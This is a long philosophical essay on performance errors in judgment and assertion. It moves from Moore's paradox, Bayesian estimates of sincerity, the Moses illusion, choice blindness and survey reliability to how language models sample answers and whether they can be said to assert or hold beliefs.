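Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, objects to Silins's use of Moore's paradox. He argues that nobody can consciously judge "I went to the pictures, but I don't believe that I did", because this would mean consciously taking both halves to be true. If he is right, Silins has explained why a judgment that nobody makes would be irrational. People can still assert the sentence, since they can assert things they don't believe.

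Gregory therefore replaces judgment with sincere assertion, either aloud or in silent speech. Suppose a meteorologist is explaining a weather system to her friend Cameron, who says "This is interesting". Gregory thinks that saying this feels different to Cameron depending on whether he means it. On the amended view, asserting something with the feeling that goes with sincerity justifies a person in thinking that they believe it. Someone who sincerely asserts Moore's sentence first gains justification for "I believe I went to the pictures" and then contradicts it.

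Gregory acknowledges that his only evidence for this feeling is introspection. His claim that Moorean judgments are impossible is also questionable, since the anxious flyer seems to make one. Gregory replies that if people could make such a judgment, it wouldn't seem irrational to them, so there would still be no paradox to explain. But people can sometimes see that they are being irrational and be unable to stop, as happens with phobias.

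Even if Gregory is right about the feeling of sincerity, speakers can't use it to tell whether they have made a performance error, because they also have it when they make one. He adapts an example in which someone who has been looking at photos of the Sydney Opera House is asked for the capital of Australia in a trivia game. They say "Sydney", and the answer feels sincere, but they soon realize they believe the capital is Canberra.

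His account also allows for a second kind of mistake. Sincerity feels the same whatever one asserts, so speakers may have to interpret their own words to know which belief they are expressing. Suppose you tell someone that your flight leaves at 9 a.m. when you meant 9 p.m. The feeling of sincerity may accurately reflect your belief that the flight leaves in the evening, but if you go by the words you hear, you will conclude that you believe it leaves in the morning. The people in the Lund experiment who accepted a planted word as their own were misled in much the same way.

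### The hearer's calculation

Hearers can't feel whether an assertion is sincere, so they need some idea of how often people say things they believe and things they don't. Roche's claim that judgments tend to match prior beliefs helps here. People who believe something tend to judge that it is so, and people who don't believe it tend not to. New information can disrupt both tendencies. For example, Gareth may believe that Hillary Clinton will be the next president when he begins to think about the question, but no longer judge that she will be after hearing on the news that she has been arrested.

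Roche thinks people seldom use new information when they are genuinely trying to find out what they believe. When relevant evidence is in plain view, they usually become interested in the question itself. If Billy and Suzy are looking at a darkening sky and he asks whether she thinks there will be a storm, he probably wants to know about the weather. Her answer tells him little about what she thought before she looked up.

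Roche doesn't say how strong the two tendencies are, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose people who believe their flight leaves at noon say "noon" 98% of the time when asked, and people who don't believe it say "noon" 3% of the time. The 3% includes every way of saying "noon" without believing it, such as lies, wrong words, performance errors and careless guesses. If the hearer has already ruled out some of these, the figure should be lower.

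Bayes's rule gives the probability that a speaker believes something once they have asserted it:

P(belief | assertion) = P(assertion | belief) × P(belief) ÷ P(assertion)

P(belief) is the prior, the probability the hearer gave to the speaker holding the belief before the speaker said anything. P(assertion) is the overall probability of hearing the claim, whether or not the speaker believes it.

Suppose Ana's brother has seen her calendar and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she believes the departure is at noon. Imagine 1,000 people in Ana's position. Of these, 100 believe it, and 98 of them say "noon". The other 900 don't believe it, but 27 of them also say "noon". So of the 125 people who say "noon", 98 believe it, or about 78%. If the prior were 50%, the same answer would raise the probability to about 97%.

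The 3% of non-believers who say "noon" affects the result much more than the 98% of believers who do. If only 90% of believers said it, Ana's brother would still be about 77% confident. But if 10% of non-believers said it, he would be only 52% confident. The way he asks can change the rate among non-believers this much. Someone who hasn't taken in the departure time could give many answers to "When does your flight leave?" but only a few to "Does your flight leave at noon?", so the second question is more likely to get a mistaken "noon".

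The figures also assume that people who believe a claim are usually more likely to assert it than people who don't. Non-believers may make a claim like Juliet's almost as often as believers do, in which case hearing it barely changes the probability that the speaker believes it.

The calculation helps with a puzzle that Silins raises for his own view. Suppose Ana reasons, "I believe my flight leaves at noon. If I believe it, I can't have judged it without believing it. So I haven't made a performance error." If her judgment justifies the first step, it seems she can rule out an error just by making the judgment, which is surely too easy.

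Silins answers that her judgment supports the first step but not the conclusion. Nobody can judge something without believing it unless they judge it, so making the judgment makes this kind of error more likely than it was before. Because every such error includes a judgment, Bayes's rule reduces to:

P(error | judgment) = P(error) ÷ P(judgment)

The result is higher than P(error) as long as an error was possible and the judgment wasn't certain in advance.

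The same thing happens with assertions. Before Ana spoke, her brother should have given a 2.7% probability to her saying "noon" without believing it. Afterwards, he should give it about 22%. The probability that she believes the departure is at noon also rises, from 10% to 78%. Both can rise because her answer rules out the most likely possibility by far, that she neither believed the departure was at noon nor would say "noon".

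Silins compares this to learning that someone's pet is hairless. That raises the probability that the pet is a hairless cat, even though it may lower the probability that the pet is a cat at all.

### When a second answer helps

A 78% probability gives Ana's brother good reason to think that she believes what she said, but he might want more evidence before he cancels lunch. Suppose he asks later and she says "noon" again. If the two answers are independent, meaning that someone without the belief is no more likely to say "noon" after having said it once, the probability rises to about 99%.

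But the cause of the first error may also affect the second answer. If Ana said "noon" because she usually takes the noon flight, she still has that habit the second time. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it. Suppose that non-believers who have said "noon" once say it again half of the time, while believers still say it 98% of the time. Her second answer then raises the probability only to about 88%.

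The table applies the same assumptions to other priors.

| Prior | After one assertion | After a second, if independent | After a second, if half of errors recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% | 88% |
| 1% | 25% | 92% | 39% |

A second question is most useful when the claim is unexpected. If Ana's brother already thought there was a 50% chance that she believed the departure was at noon, one answer is enough for most purposes. If he had given it a 1% chance, her first answer should raise his estimate to about 25%, so he should still think she probably doesn't believe it.

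Repeating an assertion is weaker evidence of belief than giving a second, independent answer. With a 10% prior, and if half of the remaining errors recur with each repetition, Ana would have to repeat "noon" five times to make her brother 99% confident that she believes it. One independent answer would have made him equally confident. If non-believers who had said "noon" once repeated it as often as believers, no number of repetitions would help. It would be better for him to ask when she needs a taxi, because she would have to work out the answer from what she believes about the departure time. But this wouldn't help if she worked it out from the "noon" she had just said.

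### What a retraction adds

Ana might also take back what she said before her brother can ask anything. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of people who say "noon" without believing it retract it within a few seconds, but only 2% of believers do. About two of the 98 believers who said "noon" would then retract it, compared with about 16 of the 27 non-believers. The probability that Ana believed her flight left at noon falls from 78% to about 11%, almost back to where it was before she spoke. If she goes on to say that her flight leaves at three, her brother has further evidence that she didn't believe it left at noon.

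If she had the chance to correct herself and didn't, the probability that she believes what she said rises from 78% to about 90% on the same assumptions. It would rise less if she had been interrupted or had left the room.

A prompt retraction is good evidence about what a speaker believed earlier because the speaker has had little time to learn anything new. Roche's tendencies apply to the correction as well as to the original claim. If Ana says "noon" and then "three" without consulting anything, at least one of the two judgments fails to match what she believed when her brother asked. The correction is usually the better guide, since people tend to pay more attention when they are checking what they have said. But a correction can also be a lapse. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra might say so, lose confidence, and change their answer to Sydney.

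Retractions are weaker evidence when something the hearer said prompted them. In Gregory's version of the flight case, the speaker says that the flight leaves at 9 a.m., and the hearer replies that it is already two in the afternoon. If the speaker had lost track of the time, this reply might give them second thoughts even if they did believe the flight left in the morning. What the speaker says next is better evidence. Someone who believed the flight left at 9 a.m. would probably think they had missed it, while someone who believed it left at 9 p.m. would just correct the time.

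When speakers retract a claim, they can also think they misjudged when they only used the wrong word. If Ana makes this mistake, her retraction is still good evidence that she didn't believe there was a noon departure, but poor evidence that she ever judged there was one.

Some people take things back because they said more than they meant to. Suppose a manager tells a new employee, "We're closing this office in May", and then adds, "Sorry, I was thinking of another branch." The manager may be correcting a performance error, but a manager who believed the office was closing and wasn't supposed to say so would also have good reason to retract the remark at once. If a fifth of believers would retract such a remark, instead of 2%, the retraction would lower the probability of belief only from 78% to about 55%. If believers would retract it more often than people who had made a mistake, the retraction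 would make belief more likely. The employee would learn more by finding out whether the manager is still booking meetings there for June.

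## Asking people again to separate slips from stable views

Asking Ana again helps only if the cause of her first mistake has gone away. Some lapses pass within seconds, but others recur whenever someone asks the same question in the same words. Psychologists have studied one of these recurring lapses since 1981.

### The Moses illusion

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson discovered this illusion. In the first study in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), participants had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still gave the tempting wrong answer to four such questions 52.3% of the time.

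These answers may not be performance errors. Someone who says "two" has not asserted that Moses took the animals. They may have read "Moses", thought of Noah, and correctly answered the question they believed they were asked. Erickson and Mattson's second study is closer to the flight case, because participants had to judge whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false. They made the mistake 26.5% of the time. Calling the statement true is close to asserting it, though a reader could still have mistaken one name for the other.

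The illusion occurs only when the false name resembles the right one in meaning. When Erickson and Mattson used "Nixon" instead of "Moses", the illusion disappeared. The leading explanation is that people compare a question with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough.

In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested another possibility, that people notice the wrong name and politely overlook it. They told some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small errors. Ignoring the errors was easier than answering literally. If people normally noticed the errors, it should have been harder, since overlooking them would have taken an extra step.

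Speckmann and Unkelbach made it even easier to object by letting participants mark any question as unanswerable. Participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false detail. In one online experiment, 200 participants then answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. They had fallen for 54% of the distorted questions, and for 52% of those where they knew the right name, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

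Paying students for accuracy didn't help much either. In two further experiments with 613 students, some gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students with nothing at stake. The students with money at stake didn't give more right answers overall, but they chose "don't know" more often.

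The Moses illusion is good evidence that people can give an answer that conflicts with what they believe, even when they are trying to be accurate. Someone who answers "two" today may well do so again next week, but asking "Who took the animals onto the ark?" reveals the mistake immediately.

### Defending an answer one never gave

The Lund group, which had replaced people's spoken words, also altered their written opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had come off, revealing the opposite of some of the statements. A person who had agreed that the state should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should. The researchers had each participant read out and explain three answers, two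 of which they had reversed.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 50% when they concerned current issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% defended at least one reversed answer so clearly that all three independent raters placed them on the side opposite their original rating. Many of the original ratings were far from neutral. Participants missed 31% of reversals even when they had marked the end of the scale.

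This failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose is called choice blindness. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested for it during the 2010 Swedish election in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. While each of 113 voters filled in a questionnaire on 12 issues, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favoured the rival coalition, then stuck it over the voter's own. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of the voters accepted a total score that put them on the rival coalition's side.

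Their voting intentions changed too. Ten percent switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to supporting one, so about 35% changed their position. The paper's headline figure, that 48% were open to changing sides, also includes 12% who were undecided throughout. In a control group of 47 voters with unaltered answers, voting intentions hardly changed.

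Someone who defends an answer they never gave may have had a lapse, in which case they should return to their original view once the false answer is out of sight. They may never have had a view and found either answer acceptable. Or they may have changed their mind while explaining themselves.

Hall and colleagues were reluctant to say that the moral opinions were not real attitudes, because that would mean half of Swedes had no settled view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also didn't want to blame the rating scale, since that would cast doubt on most other surveys. Both conclusions would be unwelcome, but that isn't evidence against them. To find out what the participants believed, someone had to ask them again later.

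Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people repeatedly about the same political proposals in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with each proposal, on a line from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite half of the line. Half of the participants were asked only to confirm each answer, while the other half were also asked to give reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week.

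Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and their views on those proposals barely changed afterwards. The results were very different when they accepted the alteration:

| Ratings on the opposite side from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted alterations, experiment 1 | 73% | 41% |
| Accepted alterations, experiment 2 | 67% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers, experiment 1 | 11% | 12% |
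| Unaltered answers, experiment 2 | 13% | 17% |

The unaltered answers were fairly stable, so most participants probably had some view on most of the proposals. But they had been less confident about the answers whose alteration they accepted, so they may have accepted some alterations because they had no view on the proposal. More than half of the accepted alterations had no visible effect on which side people took a week later, which fits either a lapse or a change of mind that wore off. The rest are hard to explain as lapses, because people kept to the new side on a fresh form that showed no altered answers.

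Giving reasons seemed to make the change larger. In estimates combining both experiments, people who only confirmed a false answer moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, and about 10 points of that remained after a week. Those who also gave reasons moved about 30 points, and about 20 remained.

This comparison is flawed because people who had to explain an answer had more opportunity to notice that it was wrong, so the false answers they still accepted may have concerned weaker views. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, the extra effect of giving reasons was not statistically significant in either experiment.

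Attempts to repeat the election study elsewhere had mixed results. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated it before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In person, 56 people noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but nobody who supported a candidate switched to the other. Online, people missed 55% of 4,848 altered answers. About 5% then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group with unaltered answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The online version moved answers just past the midpoint, so accepting one required less of a shift than in Sweden.

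People's choice of party may be firmer than their views on particular policies. About half of the Swedish voters who resisted the false score mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. But the method has also worked on other attitudes that people might expect to be firm. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback led people to see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used false feedback to influence religious attitudes in three studies.

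### Noticing and keeping quiet

Some participants may realise that an answer isn't theirs and go along with it anyway. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs. On eight occasions, the experimenters swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice as if they had picked the one they had rejected. They objected 56% of the time. After the experimenters told them about the swaps, they identified 83% of those they had let pass, and rarely picked out unswapped pairs. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures they didn't mention, which suggests surprise. Some said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment.

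Another 23 participants, who saw black-and-white photographs of faces, could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. So how often people notice a swap without reporting it varies greatly with the material, and these figures may not apply to surveys of opinion.

Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces and staged a computer crash for some of them. When the man who came to fix it seemed incompetent, 44% of the students reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there was no crash. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed clearly.

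Someone who knowingly defends a choice they didn't make isn't making a performance error, because they don't judge that they made it. Politeness could explain much of what people say while the experimenter is watching, but it is a less convincing explanation of the political views that Strandberg and colleagues measured a week later.

It can also be reasonable to trust a false record. A person who sees a mark in their own handwriting has good evidence that they made it, and may sensibly conclude that their memory is wrong. This justifies them in thinking that they gave the answer, but not that the answer is right.

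### Why survey answers change

When survey researchers ask people the same question in two separate interviews, some give a different answer the second time, although nothing obvious has happened to change their minds.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on the issues surveys ask about, and answer because an interviewer has asked them. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In Ana's case, this was the seventh explanation, that she had no settled view.

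*Are political-opinion pollsters missing ambivalence* outlines another explanation, which John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered in 1992. They argued that people have mixed feelings about many issues, and that their answers depend on which thoughts and feelings are most prominent when they are asked.

Suppose Marta can think of ten considerations about whether her town should close its high street to cars, six in favour and four against. If she answers from whichever one comes to mind first, she will say "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from her, given far enough apart, will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone who has never thought about the high street and answers at random will give matching answers 50% of the time, so we can't distinguish the two people by interviewing each of them twice. If nine of Marta's ten considerations were on the same side, her answers would agree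 82% of the time.

Marta's "yes" reflects part of what she thinks, and no lapse produced it, so it isn't a performance error. She has something like an in-between belief. An interviewer could look for signs of this by asking what went through her mind as she answered. If she mentions deliveries, air quality and her father's difficulty walking, she has probably thought about the issue before. But the choice-blindness experiments show that people can also produce good reasons on the spot, so her list is only moderately strong evidence that she has.

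Asking people how sure they are is simpler than asking them again, but Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that it doesn't reliably identify firm beliefs. Even people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects or the COVID-19 death toll gave substantially unstable answers over time. Their answers were about as stable as those of people who were certain that electrons are larger than atoms or that lasers work by focusing sound waves, claims that few people have strong political or personal reasons to hold on to.

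Stated confidence still gives some indication of which answers people will defend. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people's confidence had averaged 77 out of 100 for the answers they later defended against alteration, and 58 for those whose alteration they accepted. By contrast, people in the 2012 study who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals. It is therefore better to ask how sure someone is of a particular answer than how strong their opinions are in general.

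### Separating noise from change with three surveys

If researchers ask the same people the same question in two successive years and the correlation between their answers is 0.60, they can't tell from those two surveys why it isn't higher. People may have changed their views a lot and reported them accurately both times, or they may have kept the same views but given answers with a lot of noise, such as misreadings, lapses and careless marks on the scale.

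The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that surveying the same people a third time can, given certain assumptions, separate errors in their answers from real changes in their views. His method estimates reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people's views. It also estimates stability, which is the correlation between people's real views at two times.

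Noise weakens every correlation between surveys, however close together they are. Real change adds up over time, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third surveys more than the others. If r12 is the correlation between answers in the first and second surveys, and s12 is the stability of the underlying views over the same period, then:

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

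r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 ÷ r13

Suppose the correlations are 0.60 between the first and second surveys, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.55 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.65. The stability of people's views between the first two surveys is 0.60 divided by reliability, or about 0.92. So most of the inconsistency in their answers is noise, and their views changed only a little. If the answers had contained no noise and the correlations between successive surveys were still 0.60, the correlation between the first and third surveys would have been 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36.

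The method relies on four assumptions:

- The question is equally reliable in all three surveys.
- The noise in people's answers is unrelated to their real views.
- The noise in one survey is unrelated to the noise in the others. This fails if people remember a careless answer and repeat it.
- Anything in the first survey that helps predict people's views in the third does so only through their views in the second. This fails if people change their minds and later drift back.

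Memory can make a large difference. Suppose nobody's view changes and the true reliability is 0.55, so all three correlations should be 0.55. If people partly remember what they said last time, the correlations between neighbouring surveys might rise to 0.60. Heise's formula would then give a reliability of 0.65 and a stability of 0.92, as before, and researchers would report a change of views that never happened.

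The method also describes groups, not individuals. A reliability of 0.65 could mean that everyone answers somewhat carelessly, or that about 65% of people report their views perfectly and the other 35% answer at random, which is closer to what Converse had in mind. Heise's method also can't distinguish a performance error from a momentary belief. If Ana really believed for three seconds that the departure was at noon, and filled in the second survey at that moment, the method would treat her answer as noise.

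### Paying people to be accurate

An insincere answer repeated in all three surveys will look like a stable view. This is a particular worry with political questions. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) notes that Democrats and Republicans disagree about basic facts, such as whether inflation fell under Reagan. They may believe their answers or may be showing support for their side.

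Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this by rewarding some people for accuracy. In their first experiment, these people entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with a chance of winning that depended on how many questions they got right. This reduced the gap between the parties by about 55%, according to a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*. In their second experiment, they also paid some people for saying "don't know". They concluded that the parties' factual beliefs may differ much less than surveys suggest, and that people often recognise how little they know.

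Payment might also reduce the gap by making people think harder, in which case some of the original answers were lapses. In the Moses experiments, payment had little effect on mistakes people made in good faith, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. But those mistakes involved misleading wording, and payment may more easily correct a partisan's hasty answer.

Another objection is that people who want the money will give the answer they expect researchers to mark as correct. A Republican who distrusts official statistics might report the official inflation figure for a prize without believing it. In that case, payment would make the answers less sincere. Researchers still disagree about how much of the partisan gap reflects real differences in belief.

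Paying people to answer "don't know" can keep a survey from recording partial knowledge. If a right answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents, someone who is 30% sure of an answer earns more on average by saying "don't know".

One way around this is to ask for probabilities. Carlson and Hill did so in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, where they asked people to guess how others had voted in the 2016 presidential election and offered a small incentive for each response. Researchers can choose a payment rule under which people expect to earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, they can pay a dollar minus the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure that inflation fell can expect to earn 79 cents by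 saying "70%", but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

### A protocol for questioning people

Suppose Daniel tells an interviewer in March that the high street is more dangerous for cyclists than the ring road. To find out whether this reflects a standing belief, the interviewer could do the following:

1. Ask again after a delay. If Daniel gives the same answer in April, he probably didn't misspeak in March, and a passing lapse or a momentary belief is unlikely too. He could still be insincere or have a divided attitude. If he gives a different answer, the interviewer should ask whether he has learned anything since March, because he may have changed his mind.
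2. Reword the question. "Which road is safer for cyclists, or are they about the same?" doesn't suggest an answer. If Daniel says the ring road, he probably hadn't misread the original question or simply agreed with it. This step can also expose a lapse that the original wording would produce every time, as in the Moses illusion.
3. Ask for a consequence. The interviewer could ask which way Daniel would send a twelve-year-old on a bicycle, without mentioning what he said before. If he says the ring road, his claim is guiding his reasoning, which makes a performance error or a random guess less likely.
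4. Attach a cost to error. The interviewer could offer a small prize for getting the accident figures right, and a smaller one for "don't know". If Daniel sticks to his answer, he probably wasn't just supporting a campaign against traffic on the high street. If he switches to "don't know", he may never have had a settled view. This step works only for claims that someone can check.
5. Compare his answers with his conduct. If Daniel has taken the longer ring road to work for years in order to avoid the high street, he is probably sincere, and a divided attitude is unlikely. If he cycles down the high street every day without a good reason, one of those explanations may be right.

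Daniel's conduct before March is especially useful because the interview can't have influenced it. It is also the best evidence that he already held his view when the interviewer asked.

The later steps are less reliable if the earlier ones have given Daniel a view. Answering a question doesn't always give someone a view. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people's unaltered answers stayed much the same on average, even when they had explained them. The risk is probably greatest if Daniel guesses in March and the interviewer then reads the guess back to him as his opinion and asks him to justify it. The guess may then seem to him as much his own view as the altered answers did to people in Lund.

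The interviewer should therefore find out about his conduct first, avoid reminding him of his earlier answers, and leave "Why do you think so?" until the end. In a larger survey, researchers can interview some randomly chosen people for the first time in April. If their answers differ on average from those of people first interviewed in March, or are less extreme, the March interview probably influenced what those people now think.

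## Deciding what counts as a performance error in a language model

An interviewer who goes back to Daniel in April can't undo the March interview, but someone questioning a language model can start a new conversation that contains nothing from the old one. They can ask the same question in the same words a thousand times without any answer influencing the next. The answers may still differ, because most systems choose their words partly at random, but this randomness explains fewer errors than one might expect.

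### Drawing an answer from probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text.

Suppose Lena forwards her booking to an AI travel assistant and asks when her flight leaves. The booking says 1 p.m. For simplicity, assume each answer is a single token, and the model gives "1 p.m." a probability of 0.9 and "noon" 0.1. If the assistant samples its answers from these probabilities, about a tenth of them will be "noon".

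The operator can change this share with a setting called temperature, or T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(noon) = 0.1^(1/T) ÷ (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the odds against "noon" are 9 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and raising it to 2 reduces them to their square root, 3 to 1.

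| Temperature | "1 p.m." | "noon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |

The operator can also use greedy decoding, in which the procedure always picks the most probable token. The assistant would then never answer "noon".

A model that says "noon" with probability 0.1 has a tendency to say it, but the answer can still be a slip, because people have tendencies to slip too. There was presumably some small chance that Lena would say "noon" at breakfast, and that didn't make it part of what she believed, because her taxi booking and the rest of her plans fitted a 1 p.m. flight. Similarly, if the assistant always orders her taxi for a 1 p.m. flight, its "noon" answers look like slips because they don't fit everything else it does. If it orders the taxi for a noon flight in a tenth of conversations, the case is more like Marta's, whose answer about the high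 street depended on which consideration came to mind first.

Temperature is another reason not to read too much into a count of wrong answers, since raising it from 0.5 to 2 makes "noon" about twenty times as common without changing the model. The probability of 0.1 for "noon", however, comes from the model itself. It may reflect something like doubt, for instance if the booking also gives noon as the time check-in closes. In that case, sampling "noon" presents a weak guess as an unqualified statement.

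Small risks also add up over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a bad draw, the answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

### Whether a model asserts anything

A performance error is a judgment or a sincere assertion, so a system that can neither judge nor assert can't literally make one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert. Part of a chatbot's purpose is arguably to inform. Chatbots also produce different kinds of text, such as questions, warnings and fiction, and a false sentence worries us in an answer but not in a short story. Finally, they defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported, much as people do after asserting something.

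Critics object that asserting requires understanding one's words, being able to believe and intend things, and keeping track of what a hearer thinks. According to Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that chatbots lack the intentions that speech acts require. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't learn causal relations and therefore can't understand other minds. This argument depends on a premise about what models can learn, which experiments could overturn.

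In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for asserters that don't mention understanding. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction must be bad for the one who receives it. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button responds to its loss of credibility, but that loss isn't bad for the thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of today's chatbots.

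Their first requirement affects whether Lena's assistant has made an error. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to be correct or helpful. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model without fine-tuning doesn't have the function of describing anything. If people who write sentences like the one in the prompt continue them with "noon" a tenth of the time, a model trained only to predict text is working as it should when it does the same. "Noon" is an error only once the model's function is to tell Lena when her flight leaves.

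Other philosophers try to explain why chatbots appear to assert things without accepting that they do. One proposal is that a company asserts things through its chatbot, as a father might ask for flour through the eight-year-old he sends to the shop. Williams and Bayne reply that the request for flour can be traced to the father, whereas a particular sentence from a general-purpose chatbot cannot be traced to any person. Another proposal is that users are playing a game of make-believe, in which case any performance error belongs to a fictional character. Williams and Bayne think this ignores real differences between a chatbot and a calculator.

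They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day meets some of the requirements for assertion but not others, and they think chatbots do too, in a different mixture. This description seems reasonable, but Lena can't use it to predict whether the assistant will give the same answer tomorrow. For that, she only needs to consider the model's commitments. A commitment is a stable tendency to treat a proposition as true across prompts and tasks, whether or not the model literally believes anything. The nearest thing to a performance error is then an output that results from an identifiable failure and departs from the model's commitments.

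### Which entity would hold the belief

This definition must still specify what holds the commitment. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list three candidates from earlier work (Chalmers 2025; Goldstein and Lederman 2025; Beckmann and Butlin 2026). The belief could belong to the underlying model, which is the same in every conversation. It could belong to one instance, meaning the model together with the text of a single conversation. Or it could belong to a persona the model takes on, such as a cheerful travel agent.

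Goldstein and Lederman describe a view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Deciding which entity has them would then be partly a matter of finding which attribution gives the best predictions.

Smolin and Wilder show how to test this by branching conversations. They let a model reason about a problem for a while, copy the conversation at that point, and let the copies continue separately. They then compare the beliefs they infer from each copy's answers. These beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so a model can hold views in one conversation that it doesn't hold in general.

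Whether an answer is a performance error can depend on whether we attribute the relevant belief to the underlying model, the conversation or the persona. Suppose Lena mistakenly tells the assistant that the airline has moved her flight to noon, and it later answers "noon". The underlying model has nothing stored about her flight, so any commitment about it must belong to this conversation. The answer is false but fits that commitment, so it is not a performance error. Suppose instead that a game designer instructs a model to play a quiz contestant who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The answer "Sydney" conflicts with what the underlying model has stored but fits the persona's belief, so it is closer to acting than to a performance error.

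When an answer concerns facts that someone supplied in the conversation, it makes sense to compare it with the rest of that conversation. For general knowledge, the underlying model is usually the better standard, unless the prompt gives the model a role. In either case, anyone who calls an answer a performance error should say whose commitment it departs from.

### What models make of Moore's paradox

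One might test whether models grasp assertion by using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", the kind that Moore found absurd. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assertion and Belief* with Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding different endings. One was coherent ("but that's okay"), one was a contradiction ("but it isn't"), and one was Moorean ("but I don't believe that"). They asked each model whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say each sentence sincerely. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often, and the contradictions least often.

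The models' answers depended on more than familiar wording. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't raise acceptance in any family of models. But acceptance rose when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, rather than asserting it, and adding her own comment. The rise was 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering and 40 when they didn't. For the coherent sentences, the rises were only 6 and 15 points.

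So far the models seem to grasp what assertion involves. Zheng and colleagues then asked each model, separately, what Robin would be likely to say in each of 12 situations and which of those situations she was likely to be in, given what she had said. A listener who understands a sentence by thinking about the speaker should give matching answers.

The models' answers about what Robin would say often didn't match their answers about which situation she was likely to be in. When Robin had good evidence that something was true but believed that it wasn't, most models judged that she would assert her belief instead of the Moorean sentence. Yet when they were told that she had said the Moorean sentence, they treated this situation as likely. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that they had ruled out when asked what Robin would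 say.

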